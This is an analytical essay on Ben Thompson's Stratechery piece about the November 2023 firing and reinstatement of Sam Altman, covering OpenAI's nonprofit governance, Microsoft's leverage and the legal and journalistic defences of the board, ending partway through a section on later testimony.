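# Ben Thompson's "OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain" and the defence of OpenAI's board

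## How OpenAI was governed, and the five days in November 2023

The technology analyst Ben Thompson published the essay *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* on 20 November 2023 in Stratechery, a newsletter on technology business and strategy. Three days earlier, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. It was the board of a charity, and its directors owed their duty to a stated mission rather than to investors. Thompson argued that this arrangement had defeated its own purpose and delivered OpenAI's work to Microsoft, its largest backer. Other writers replied that the board existed to put the mission before money, and that its mandate was worth defending even if the directors had used it badly.

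Thompson was a business analyst with some inside knowledge of Microsoft. According to Fortune's *Ben Thompson / Stratechery*, he worked at Apple, Microsoft and Automattic, the developer of WordPress, and started the newsletter Stratechery in 2013.

### A charity with a company beneath it

Altman, Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its legal entity, OpenAI, Inc., was a Delaware charity with no shareholders. Its founding papers, which are in California's charity registry with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), say that no private person may benefit from its income or assets. The founders pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI said it received only about $130 million of that, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Musk left the board in February 2018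 and stopped funding the laboratory.

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise such sums and still serve its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. So it set up what it called a capped-profit company, in which investors and employees could hold stakes and earn a return up to a limit. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times the money they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. The Economist reported that OpenAI had since changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025.

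The nonprofit kept control, and the company's operating agreement, the contract that governs a company of this type, stated the purpose of that control. Thompson quotes the central passage, which requires the company to put the mission and the principles in OpenAI's Charter ahead of earning money. The company "may never make a profit", and it may put all its cash back into research without owing anything to its investors. OpenAI printed the warning in large purple boxes at the start of its paperwork, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter comes first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

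That passage relies on the idea of fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors to act for a given beneficiary or purpose. OpenAI's directors owed this duty to the mission, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, who can vote them out. No investor, customer or employee of OpenAI had a vote. The Economist described the board as answerable only to itself, which is a slight overstatement because California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state.

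By 2023 OpenAI's structure had several layers, which the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. The nonprofit governed the commercial side through a managing company it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC. Employees and venture capital firms held their stakes through a holding company, over which the nonprofit had full governance rights, according to a structure map that Fortune (2023) reviewed. At the bottom was OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company in which Microsoft was a minority owner. Investors therefore owned much of the business but had no say in governing it. This lasted until October 2025, when the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Directors of such a for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

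### What Microsoft had bought

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019. By November 2023 it had pledged as much as $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Much of this was in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Thompson noted that Microsoft had yet to hand over a large part of it. Fan and Nguyen explain that in return, subject to the profit cap, Microsoft would receive up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a certain portion of its investment.

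Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. A lead investor would normally ask for one and get it, but BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* said that a board with a mission to serve had no need to give its funders a say. Microsoft's executives had been presenting this as a strength. On 10 November, a week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference audience in Paris whether they would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one person, by which he meant Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

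Microsoft did have a licence, which Thompson described as perpetual and covering all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI. That included source code and model weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a model). A company with both, and the engineers to use them, could keep running and developing OpenAI's systems without OpenAI's help. Thompson also understood that the most recent agreement had dropped an earlier clause barring Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI on its own.

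The AGI exclusion dated from the start of the partnership. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to July 2019, when OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the nonprofit board was to decide when OpenAI had built it. On paper, the directors could one day have placed OpenAI's most valuable system beyond Microsoft's reach, but this power may have been weaker than it looked. Willison recounts a report from December 2024 that an undisclosed 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. If that agreement was already in force in November 2023, the directors had less discretion than outsiders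 supposed. Either way, nobody had declared AGI, so the exclusion did not yet keep anything from Microsoft.

### Six directors and a majority of four

The board had six members at the start of November 2023. Three ran OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independents voted Altman out.

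A board of six was small for a company of this value. In March 2019 the board had eight members, and a removal would have taken five votes. Several directors then left, often citing conflicts of interest. One was the investor Reid Hoffman, who stepped down in March 2023.

OpenAI's bylaws allowed four people to act so suddenly. In the version filed in 2017, the directors are also the charity's "members", a legal role close to that of shareholders, and only members can elect or remove a director. They can do so without a meeting or prior notice if as many of them sign a written consent as would be needed to carry the vote at a full meeting, which is four on a board of six. They also don't have to give a reason, because the bylaws allow removal "with or without cause".

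The rules are stricter for dismissing a chief executive, which is a decision for the board. A special meeting requires at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting requires the written consent of all directors. But four members can avoid these obstacles by first removing the other two as directors. The four are then the whole board and can dismiss any officer immediately by unanimous consent. They may or may not have taken exactly these steps, but Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reports that Brockman did not know about the meeting to fire Altman beforehand, though he chaired the board.

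### 17 to 22 November 2023

The directors announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November. In a statement on the company's website, they gave one reason (OpenAI, 2023). After a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. They gave no examples, and fuller reasons came out only later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was to keep his job, but he resigned within hours. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

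Investors spent the weekend trying to reverse the firing. Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture fund, led the effort. It had a particular reason to, because it had been about to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees of a private company ordinarily cannot sell their shares, so for many of them this was the chance to turn years of paper wealth into cash. The firing derailed the sale, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) recounts.

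On Sunday 19 November Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire him and Brockman. The directors refused, and that night they replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. At 11.53 p.m. Pacific time, Nadella announced on Twitter that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

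Thompson finished the essay after that announcement, most likely in the early hours of Monday 20 November, Pacific time. He quotes Nadella's post and gives its time to the minute, but doesn't mention the staff letter that dominated Monday's news. When he wrote, the board had held out against its investors, Shear was interim CEO and Altman was going to Microsoft. Thompson expected "a good portion" of OpenAI's talent to follow Altman. He could not know that nearly all of the staff would threaten to do so, that one of the four directors would change sides, or that Altman would be back at OpenAI within three days.

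At 5.15 on Monday morning Sutskever, whom staff had been pressing all weekend, changed sides and wrote on Twitter: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." The letter appeared shortly afterwards, with his signature on it. The signatories told the directors that they had undermined OpenAI's mission and, in a passage that TheWrap's *More Than 500 OpenAI Employees Call for Company Board to Resign* quotes, that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Unless the board resigned and took Altman back, the signatories would leave for Microsoft. Early reports put their number at about 500, and by the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed.

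The number is striking, but it is hard to tell from it what the signatories thought of the mission. Nadella's offer extended to any OpenAI employee, so they risked little by threatening to leave. They also stood to lose the share sale if OpenAI fell apart. None of this shows that money moved them, and many may have trusted Altman more than four directors who would not explain themselves. Still, they had signed paperwork accepting that they might one day lose their stakes for the sake of the mission, and the board's decision conflicted with their financial interest.

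Pressure also came from outside OpenAI. Venture investors were looking into legal action, although without votes they had few obvious ways to force the directors out. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit. Customers began approaching rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere, and Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who applied. Nadella told interviewers that he would keep backing Altman at either company and that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance whatever happened, adding that "surprises are bad." Microsoft also supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's systems, and Confino pointed out that it could withhold them, which no bylaw could prevent.

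The three remaining directors held out through Monday. Late on Tuesday 21 November they reached an agreement with Altman, and he returned as chief executive the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, and the employees' share sale was going ahead again within days.

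## Thompson's argument, step by step

The directors still held their seats when Thompson published, but he thought they had already lost. He concluded from their defeat that OpenAI's structure worked against its mission. He also drew a far broader conclusion, that a for-profit corporation is the only right way to organise a company.

### Five linked claims

Thompson mixes news, self-criticism and analysis in the Stratechery essay, and he does not number his claims. Put in order, they run as follows:

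1. The board's job was not to make money. It owed nothing to shareholders, so if the directors believed that Altman was not building AI that benefits humanity, they had the power to fire him, and in using it they were doing their job.
2. The same freedom made OpenAI an unstable partner. Microsoft had put OpenAI's models into products from Windows to Office, was building data centres to suit them and had just released a chip tuned to run them. It had staked all this on an organisation with no duty to protect Microsoft's investment.
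3. OpenAI had accepted Microsoft's terms because of the cost of computing. It had ruled out an ordinary venture capital deal, so it surrendered its intellectual property in exchange for Azure credits.
4. The directors therefore had authority but no leverage. Thompson credits them with an "admirable willingness" to act on their convictions, but says they lacked "the capital to be truly independent" because OpenAI was not a for-profit company.
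5. As a result, a charity committed to developing AI safely had handed its work to one of the largest for-profit companies on earth, and would probably soon hand over many of its staff. Its structure was "misaligned" with its mission. An organisation cannot set people's incentives "by fiat", that is, by writing into its rules what they ought to care about, because no rule foresees every situation. Self-interest, Thompson holds, aligns people and companies better.

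Thompson borrows the word "misaligned" from AI safety research, where it describes a system that pursues something other than what its designers intended.

Thompson is more generous to the board than much of Silicon Valley was that weekend. People in the industry were shocked that directors would destroy so much value, and he replied that value to investors was not the board's concern. But he was guessing at the board's motive. The board had complained only about Altman's candour, and the story of a clash between a commercial "tribe" and one that feared AI came from press reports.

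He also misattributes a quotation. He writes that OpenAI's charter "specifically states" that OpenAI is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Those words are not in the Charter OpenAI published in 2018, where the nearest equivalent is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Lawyers also use "charter" for a certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI's certificate, which The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reproduces in part, has different wording: the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The phrase comes from the 2015 launch post and from OpenAI's tax filings, both of which Thompson quotes correctly earlier in the essay. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found it in every filing from 2016 to 2023. The error does little to weaken Thompson's argument, because the operating agreement, which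 he also quotes, puts the mission ahead of profit more plainly.

Thompson's description of Microsoft as an investor without rights needs a larger correction. GeekWire reported on an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026. The memo listed "Major Decisions" that required investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Each investor's say depended on how much it had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it had an effective veto. But Thompson was right about the decision to fire Altman. The reported list does not include the choice of chief executive, and the board did not consult Microsoft beforehand.

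### Acquiring OpenAI "for $0"

The best-known line in the essay is that one could "make the case that Microsoft just acquired OpenAI for $0". A company that buys an AI laboratory wants its technology, its researchers and the means to run its systems. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the data centres. It lacked people who could develop the technology further, and after Nadella's announcement it seemed to have them. Because Microsoft was not buying OpenAI, it would pay the owners nothing, and Thompson saw no risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

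Nadella sounded just as confident about Microsoft's position in remarks that Windows Central quotes: "We have all the IP rights and all the capability."

The price would not have been zero, however. By the evening of Saturday 18 November, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to house Altman's team. According to GeekWire, Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, because it would have to match their pay and the stakes OpenAI had promised them. Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* discusses text messages in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost at $25 billion without Sutskever's stake and $29 billion with it. Siegler thinks that payments to OpenAI's outside investors, if Microsoft chose to make them, would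 have pushed the total well past $30 billion. Thompson could not have known any of this. He was wrong about the price but had good reason to call it a bargain, since even $30 billion was far below the $86 billion valuation in the pending share sale.

Microsoft would also have received less than the whole company. Nadella testified in the trial that Piedmont Exedra (2026) covered that OpenAI had kept the right to sell its own technology. OpenAI also owned ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million weekly users and which Thompson himself calls OpenAI's "trump card". The staff had not moved yet, so this part of the "acquisition" was still a forecast.

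### What each side could withhold

To have leverage is to be able to withhold something that others need, at a cost one can bear. On the morning of 20 November the positions were roughly these:

| | Could withhold | Stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Altman's job, its own resignations, and further research, which it could slow or stop | Most of the staff, and with them its means of pursuing the mission |
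| Microsoft | Computing power, most of the $10 billion it had promised in January, and jobs for staff who left | The developer of models on which its own products relied, and perhaps that developer's researchers, to a rival |
| Altman | His return, his move to Microsoft, and his help in keeping the staff together | The leadership of OpenAI and ChatGPT, but no direct stake, since he held none |
| The staff | The work of running and improving OpenAI's systems | The share sale, and perhaps the value of their remaining stakes |

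Microsoft looks strongest on paper. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023), published a day before Thompson's essay, explained that OpenAI relied on Microsoft for all its computing and could not easily move to another provider because specialised chips were scarce. If Microsoft cut it off, OpenAI might have a case for breach of contract, but the damage would come long before a court could act.

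Microsoft could not easily do this, though. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. He made no threats in public. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and looked forward to working with Shear. Altman also had leverage. Courthouse News reported from the trial that Nadella wanted to stop him and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google.

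Leaving was riskier for the staff than the letter suggested. Fortune (2023) called the share sale "as good as dead" without Altman at OpenAI, and he would not be there if everyone followed him to Microsoft. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did not publicly promise to match their compensation until Tuesday 21 November. According to Wccftech, several current and former employees later told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff to get Altman reinstated.

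Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of employees' threat to leave and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The three independent directors had no money at stake, so nobody could put financial pressure on them. But they cared what became of OpenAI, and if they held out, they might be left with an empty company while Microsoft continued the same work with the same people. This supports Thompson's claim that the board had authority without leverage.

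### Was the nonprofit form to blame?

Thompson's explanation of that weakness is less convincing. He says the board had no leverage because OpenAI was not a for-profit company that could raise enough capital to be independent. Yet OpenAI did have venture investors. Khosla Ventures was among the first investors in the capped-profit company, and in April 2023 several venture firms bought $300 million of shares at a valuation of $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023). But such purchases mostly paid people who already held stakes. Kahn notes that only Microsoft had put large sums into OpenAI itself. OpenAI needed that money, having lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million.

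An ordinary company might have found more backers, since it could have offered them votes and unlimited returns. But the limit on returns does not seem to have deterred investors much. In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make its real money from Azure.

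Kahn also blames the structure, but he thinks the fatal step came in 2019, when OpenAI turned to a single corporation for most of its cash and computing power. That fits the history in GeekWire's documents. As a pure charity, OpenAI had changed suppliers fairly easily. It moved from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's in 2016, and when Microsoft found a large project too expensive in 2017, OpenAI took that project to Google. In 2019 Microsoft got a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing in return for the first $1 billion. A for-profit startup could have signed the same contract and become just as dependent. OpenAI may have had little choice, though. Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to take the risk. He had an interest in saying so, but no other company is known to have made a comparable offer.

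For-profit startups have since proved vulnerable in much the same way. In March 2024 Microsoft hired much of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and licensed its technology without buying the company. Siegler sees the plan for OpenAI as the model for that deal and for similar ones by Microsoft's rivals.

More capital, even enough for its own data centres, would not have solved the board's most urgent problem either, which was that 747 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Toner's testimony was about staff leaving, and they could have gone somewhere other than Microsoft, because Salesforce was offering to match their pay.

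Thompson's point is partly right. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company, its investors would probably have had seats on the board, and the directors would have been unlikely to fire a successful chief executive against the investors' wishes. But that would have prevented the conflict by removing the board's independence, rather than giving an independent board the means to win.

### Self-interest and the single case

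There was already plenty of self-interest inside OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, it said one purpose was to attract employees with "startup-like equity". The founders had foreseen that money might sway directors, so they let only a minority of the board hold stakes and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. They had no equivalent protection against pressure from employees, who had no vote but could leave. Kahn observed during the crisis that venture investors had almost no direct power over the board, but could give employees a reason to quit, or at least threaten to, by threatening to abandon the share sale.

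So equity in the commercial arm did weaken the board, but it does not explain everyone's conduct. Sutskever voted to fire Altman even though he held a stake worth about $4 billion (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*). He testified that he reversed himself because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary," according to Piedmont Exedra.

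This makes the episode a poor test of Thompson's claim that self-interest works better than incentives by fiat, because OpenAI used both. It placed a board bound to a mission above employees and investors who would gain from growth, and when they came into conflict, the board gave way. Thompson concludes that the board was the mistake, but a reader who cared more about the mission could conclude from the same events that it was the equity. Without the equity, though, OpenAI might never have hired those employees.

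Thompson also needs a reason to think that a for-profit OpenAI would have served the mission better. He objects that a charity's work ended up with a profit-seeking company, but if OpenAI had been for-profit, as he recommends, the work would have belonged to such a company from the start. Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI, so passing work to others is not a failure in itself. OpenAI also promised not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Thompson could have argued that giving so much to Microsoft broke that promise, but he does not.

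His general claim about companies goes well beyond his evidence. One failure is enough to refute the idea that a charity's legal control will always keep a company to its mission, but it cannot establish that every alternative to the for-profit corporation fails, especially when other factors were involved: the directors would not explain themselves, a lucrative share sale was pending, and the only supplier of computing power already had a licence to the technology. Isolating the effect of legal form would require comparing OpenAI with mission-controlled companies that had several suppliers, and with for-profit startups that had only one. The one-line summary in Stratechery's *November 2023* (2023) is easier to defend because it is only about OpenAI, which it describes as "what should have been a for-profit company organized the wrong way".

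### Concessions and forecasts

Thompson had long supported Nadella's leadership, and he concedes that his analysis of the OpenAI partnership "was lacking" because he had not seen how risky it was to depend on a partner with no duty to make money. He allows that the board may have had good cause to fire Altman, and endorses a column by the journalist Eric Newcomer that called for patience until more facts were known. He also notes that he has publicly opposed both "AI doomers" and calls for regulation, so he says he is wary of an account of the weekend that confirms what he already believed.

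Thompson had also worried about Altman's lack of equity before the firing. In a paragraph he cut from an earlier article on OpenAI's developer conference, he wrote that it made him "more nervous than relieved". He thinks that making money and answering to shareholders keep a leader's "more messianic impulses in check". This is the nearest he comes to a positive argument for the for-profit form, and the firing complicates it. Altman had no shareholders to answer to, but he did have a board, and for a few days it provided the check that Thompson had found missing. Thompson sees the irony that the arrangements he feared would leave Altman unconstrained had cost Altman his job. He adds that Altman's choice of Microsoft supports the view that Altman mainly wants power over AI.

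His forecasts assumed that the move to Microsoft would go ahead. He wrote that Altman and Microsoft were now "in the driver seat of AI", because they had the technology and the money, would soon have the team, and would not have to coordinate with a separate company. Customers who wanted OpenAI's models would do better to get them through Azure. OpenAI would lose much of its talent and keep only its more cautious staff, under a chief executive who put the probability of AI doom at between 5 and 50 per cent. OpenAI had been the company most likely to join the five technology giants, but this now seemed less likely, though not impossible. Google might have to make significant changes, since its Gemini model was late and its cloud business was slowing. Anthropic had looked like a big winner twelve hours earlier, but its future as an independent company now seemed "increasingly tenuous", and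 Thompson thought it made sense as part of Amazon's cloud business.

Thompson based these forecasts on his view that AI was, at least in the short to medium term, a "sustaining innovation", a term from the Harvard scholar Clayton Christensen. A sustaining innovation improves the products that established firms already sell, so it tends to make them stronger. A disruptive innovation starts in a simple or neglected part of a market, usually as something cheaper or easier to obtain, and improves until it displaces those firms, as IEEE's *Disruptive Innovation* explains. The same technology can be sustaining for one company and disruptive for another. In Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five*, from January 2023, Thompson observed that mobile computing was disruptive for Microsoft, while software sold as an online service was sustaining because it suited the company's existing business.

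Thompson thought AI would favour the largest companies because hardly anyone else could raise the money it required. If he was right, a for-profit OpenAI would probably have needed a partner like Microsoft too. His own example is Anthropic. It was not a charity and had deals with both Google and Amazon, but he still doubted it could survive alone.

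## The case for the board's mandate, and the later evidence on why it fired Altman

Thompson conceded that the directors may have had good cause to fire Altman, but he gave more weight to the fact that they lost. Other writers focused more on what a charity's directors are for and what they should do when they no longer believe their chief executive. None of them replied to Thompson by name, and most thought the board had handled the firing badly.

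### What the law asks of a charity's directors

In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), the legal scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz argue that the directors owe their duties to the charity in light of its purposes. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives those purposes as the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. Directors who cannot supervise a chief executive cannot tell whether he is advancing those purposes. The four directors who removed Altman seemed to be worried about that, and if so, the scholars write, they were "acting responsibly". The scholars give the staff's letter little weight, saying it might have meant more if the employees had not stood to profit from the company's valuation.

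Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, took a similar view five days after Altman's return. Skeet (2023) argued in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* that nonprofit directors have a special duty to see that the organisation meets its mission, and have cause to act if they feel the chief executive is not fulfilling it. She held that if the mission calls for caution, the board should be cautious, even if that makes a poor pitch to investors. She admitted that outsiders did not yet know how Altman had failed to be straightforward, so her approval rested on the directors' role rather than proof of what he had done.

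She also raises a difficulty for her own side. Directors must look after a charity's assets prudently, and OpenAI could neither research nor deploy anything if most of its staff left or its money ran out. The staff's letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023), alleged that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This is a defensible reading of the mission, which is about humanity and does not require that OpenAI survive, but it was disastrous as a message to 770 anxious employees. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, later pointed out in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors did not act on it. He argues that by stepping down and restoring Altman, they showed that they preferred to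 keep the company alive.

The most careful legal doubts come from Foley & Lardner. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, judges nonprofit directors by standards its courts developed for ordinary companies. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own, and the firm saw no sign that any of the four directors stood to gain personally. It was less sure that the law allows a board to favour "all of humanity" to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. But those investors and employees had agreed in writing that the mission came first, so it is hard to see what grounds they would have for complaint. The firm also suggested that the board should have let Altman's success in raising money outweigh the harm it believed he was doing to the mission, and treated his swift reinstatement as proof. But his reinstatement shows how strong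 his position was, which doesn't settle what the directors' duty was.

The duty of care is a bigger problem for the board. It requires directors to inform themselves reasonably before they decide, and Delaware's courts tend to favour boards that consult independent advisers. Foley & Lardner doubted that the directors had done enough, since they seemed to ignore the pending share sale and had no plan for the reaction. The firm could not tell whether they had taken any outside advice. It also advised clients not to confuse legal control with actual power, which is close to Thompson's point about leverage.

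### Why OpenAI had such a board

Casey Newton, in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023), asks readers to consider why the founders wanted this kind of board before blaming it for the fiasco. In 2015 the founders considered three models and chose a nonprofit. They saw no feasible way to get a government project started, and they rejected a venture-backed startup because they thought a single for-profit company should not control the superintelligence they hoped to build. Newton argues that most people will never care how much OpenAI was worth, but they will care what it built and how it used it, including which jobs it destroyed. He says somebody has to weigh those things, and that a for-profit company has reason to find such questions "extremely annoying" because they slow its products down.

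Newton thought the directors had grounds for concern. He cites a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI released ChatGPT more because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot first than because it was sure of the benefits. Altman was also seeking billions of dollars for a separate company to make AI chips. If OpenAI's purpose was to develop AI cautiously, he had an obvious conflict of interest in trying to speed up the supply of chips.

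Yet Newton writes that although the board might turn out to have been a good steward of the mission, it was also responsible for OpenAI as an institution, and "in that, it failed entirely". He believed that the board could not have beaten Altman even with better communication, because ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to the staff. Thompson agrees with him on this, but they disagree about the cause. Newton can imagine the same structure working if Altman had stuck to one job and managed his board's concerns. That is possible, but a structure that works only when the chief executive cooperates is a weak safeguard against one who doesn't.

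Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more reluctant to explain the weekend while it was still going on. He reported that people worried about extinction from AI saw the firing as exactly the situation OpenAI had designed its structure for. He did not accept that the fight was simply between those people and those who wanted to go faster. Altman had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, and OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. But Mowshowitz called the execution of the firing "massively botched" and said that if the directors had good reasons, they needed to share them.

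His collection of facts also includes a remark that shows how differently the board and Thompson measured success. In January 2023, ten months before the firing, the director Adam D'Angelo told Forbes that there was "no outcome" in which OpenAI became one of the big five technology companies, and that he hoped it could do more good than that. Thompson counted it as a loss that the firing made OpenAI less likely to join them.

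### A chief executive the directors did not believe

Eric Newcomer's column *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, which Thompson endorsed, came closest to the reasons the directors later gave. Newcomer's sources told him that some directors believed they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what Altman told them. He did not expect any single scandal to emerge. He also noted that the board had been useful to Altman, who had told Congress "we are governed by a nonprofit" to reassure it. Newcomer argued that if the board's existence was a reason to trust OpenAI, the public should take it seriously when the board lost its trust in Altman.

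Newcomer also cited three earlier splits: the departure of the researchers who founded Anthropic, the break with Musk, and Altman's exit from the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which a source said had asked him to leave. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has since denied that it fired him. These episodes show that Altman had fallen out with colleagues before, but they are little evidence of what he told OpenAI's directors. Newcomer also saw that the firing could backfire, because if Altman left with the staff, he might end up with more personal authority over AI at a company without a board like OpenAI's.

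Helen Toner gave her own account on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but after years of this all four directors had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). As examples, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

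Skeet had already criticised that paper. She thought a director who published such a comparison breached her duty of loyalty, and that Toner should have resigned before writing it. The complaint is fair and gave Altman a legitimate reason to want Toner gone, but if he misled the other directors about it, the complaint did not justify that.

### The WilmerHale review and the exchange in The Economist

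By then Altman had an official finding in his favour, from the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired to review the firing. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns.

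Together, "did not mandate" and "within its broad discretion" mean that the directors were free either to keep Altman or to dismiss him. The findings don't establish whether dismissing him was wise or whether he had lied. The criticism of the procedure is more damaging to the board, because it supports Foley & Lardner's doubts about the duty of care.

In a guest article in The Economist in May 2024, summarised by The Decoder, Toner and Tasha McCauley accused Altman of working against the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had chaired the committee overseeing WilmerHale's review, replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims. WilmerHale had conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old directors had not fired Altman because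 they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because it was moving too fast. Nor had they acted over the company's finances or over what it had told investors, customers and business partners. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

The reply does not rebut the main accusation. Toner and McCauley complained about what Altman told the board, and WilmerHale's list does not include statements to the board. Altman's openness with the new directors in 2024 is weak evidence of how he had treated the old ones. Taylor and Summers also pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a good answer to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it does not explain why the directors had to learn about it from Twitter.

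There are doubts about the review itself too. Altman testified in 2026 that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and was replaced by one that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The old directors had asked Taylor and Summers to serve, so the new board was not simply Altman's choice, but it had little reason to reopen a crisis that had nearly emptied the company. WilmerHale never released a written report, so outsiders have to trust the board's summary. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Mowshowitz draws on an investigation by The New Yorker to argue that the inquiry looked mainly for possible crimes and passed over the broader question of Altman's honesty.

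### The memos and the sworn testimony

That investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, appeared in April 2026 and described two sets of documents about Altman. Ilya Sutskever had assembled about 70 pages of messages from Slack, the workplace chat service, and sent them to fellow directors in a form that would disappear. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, had kept his own notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

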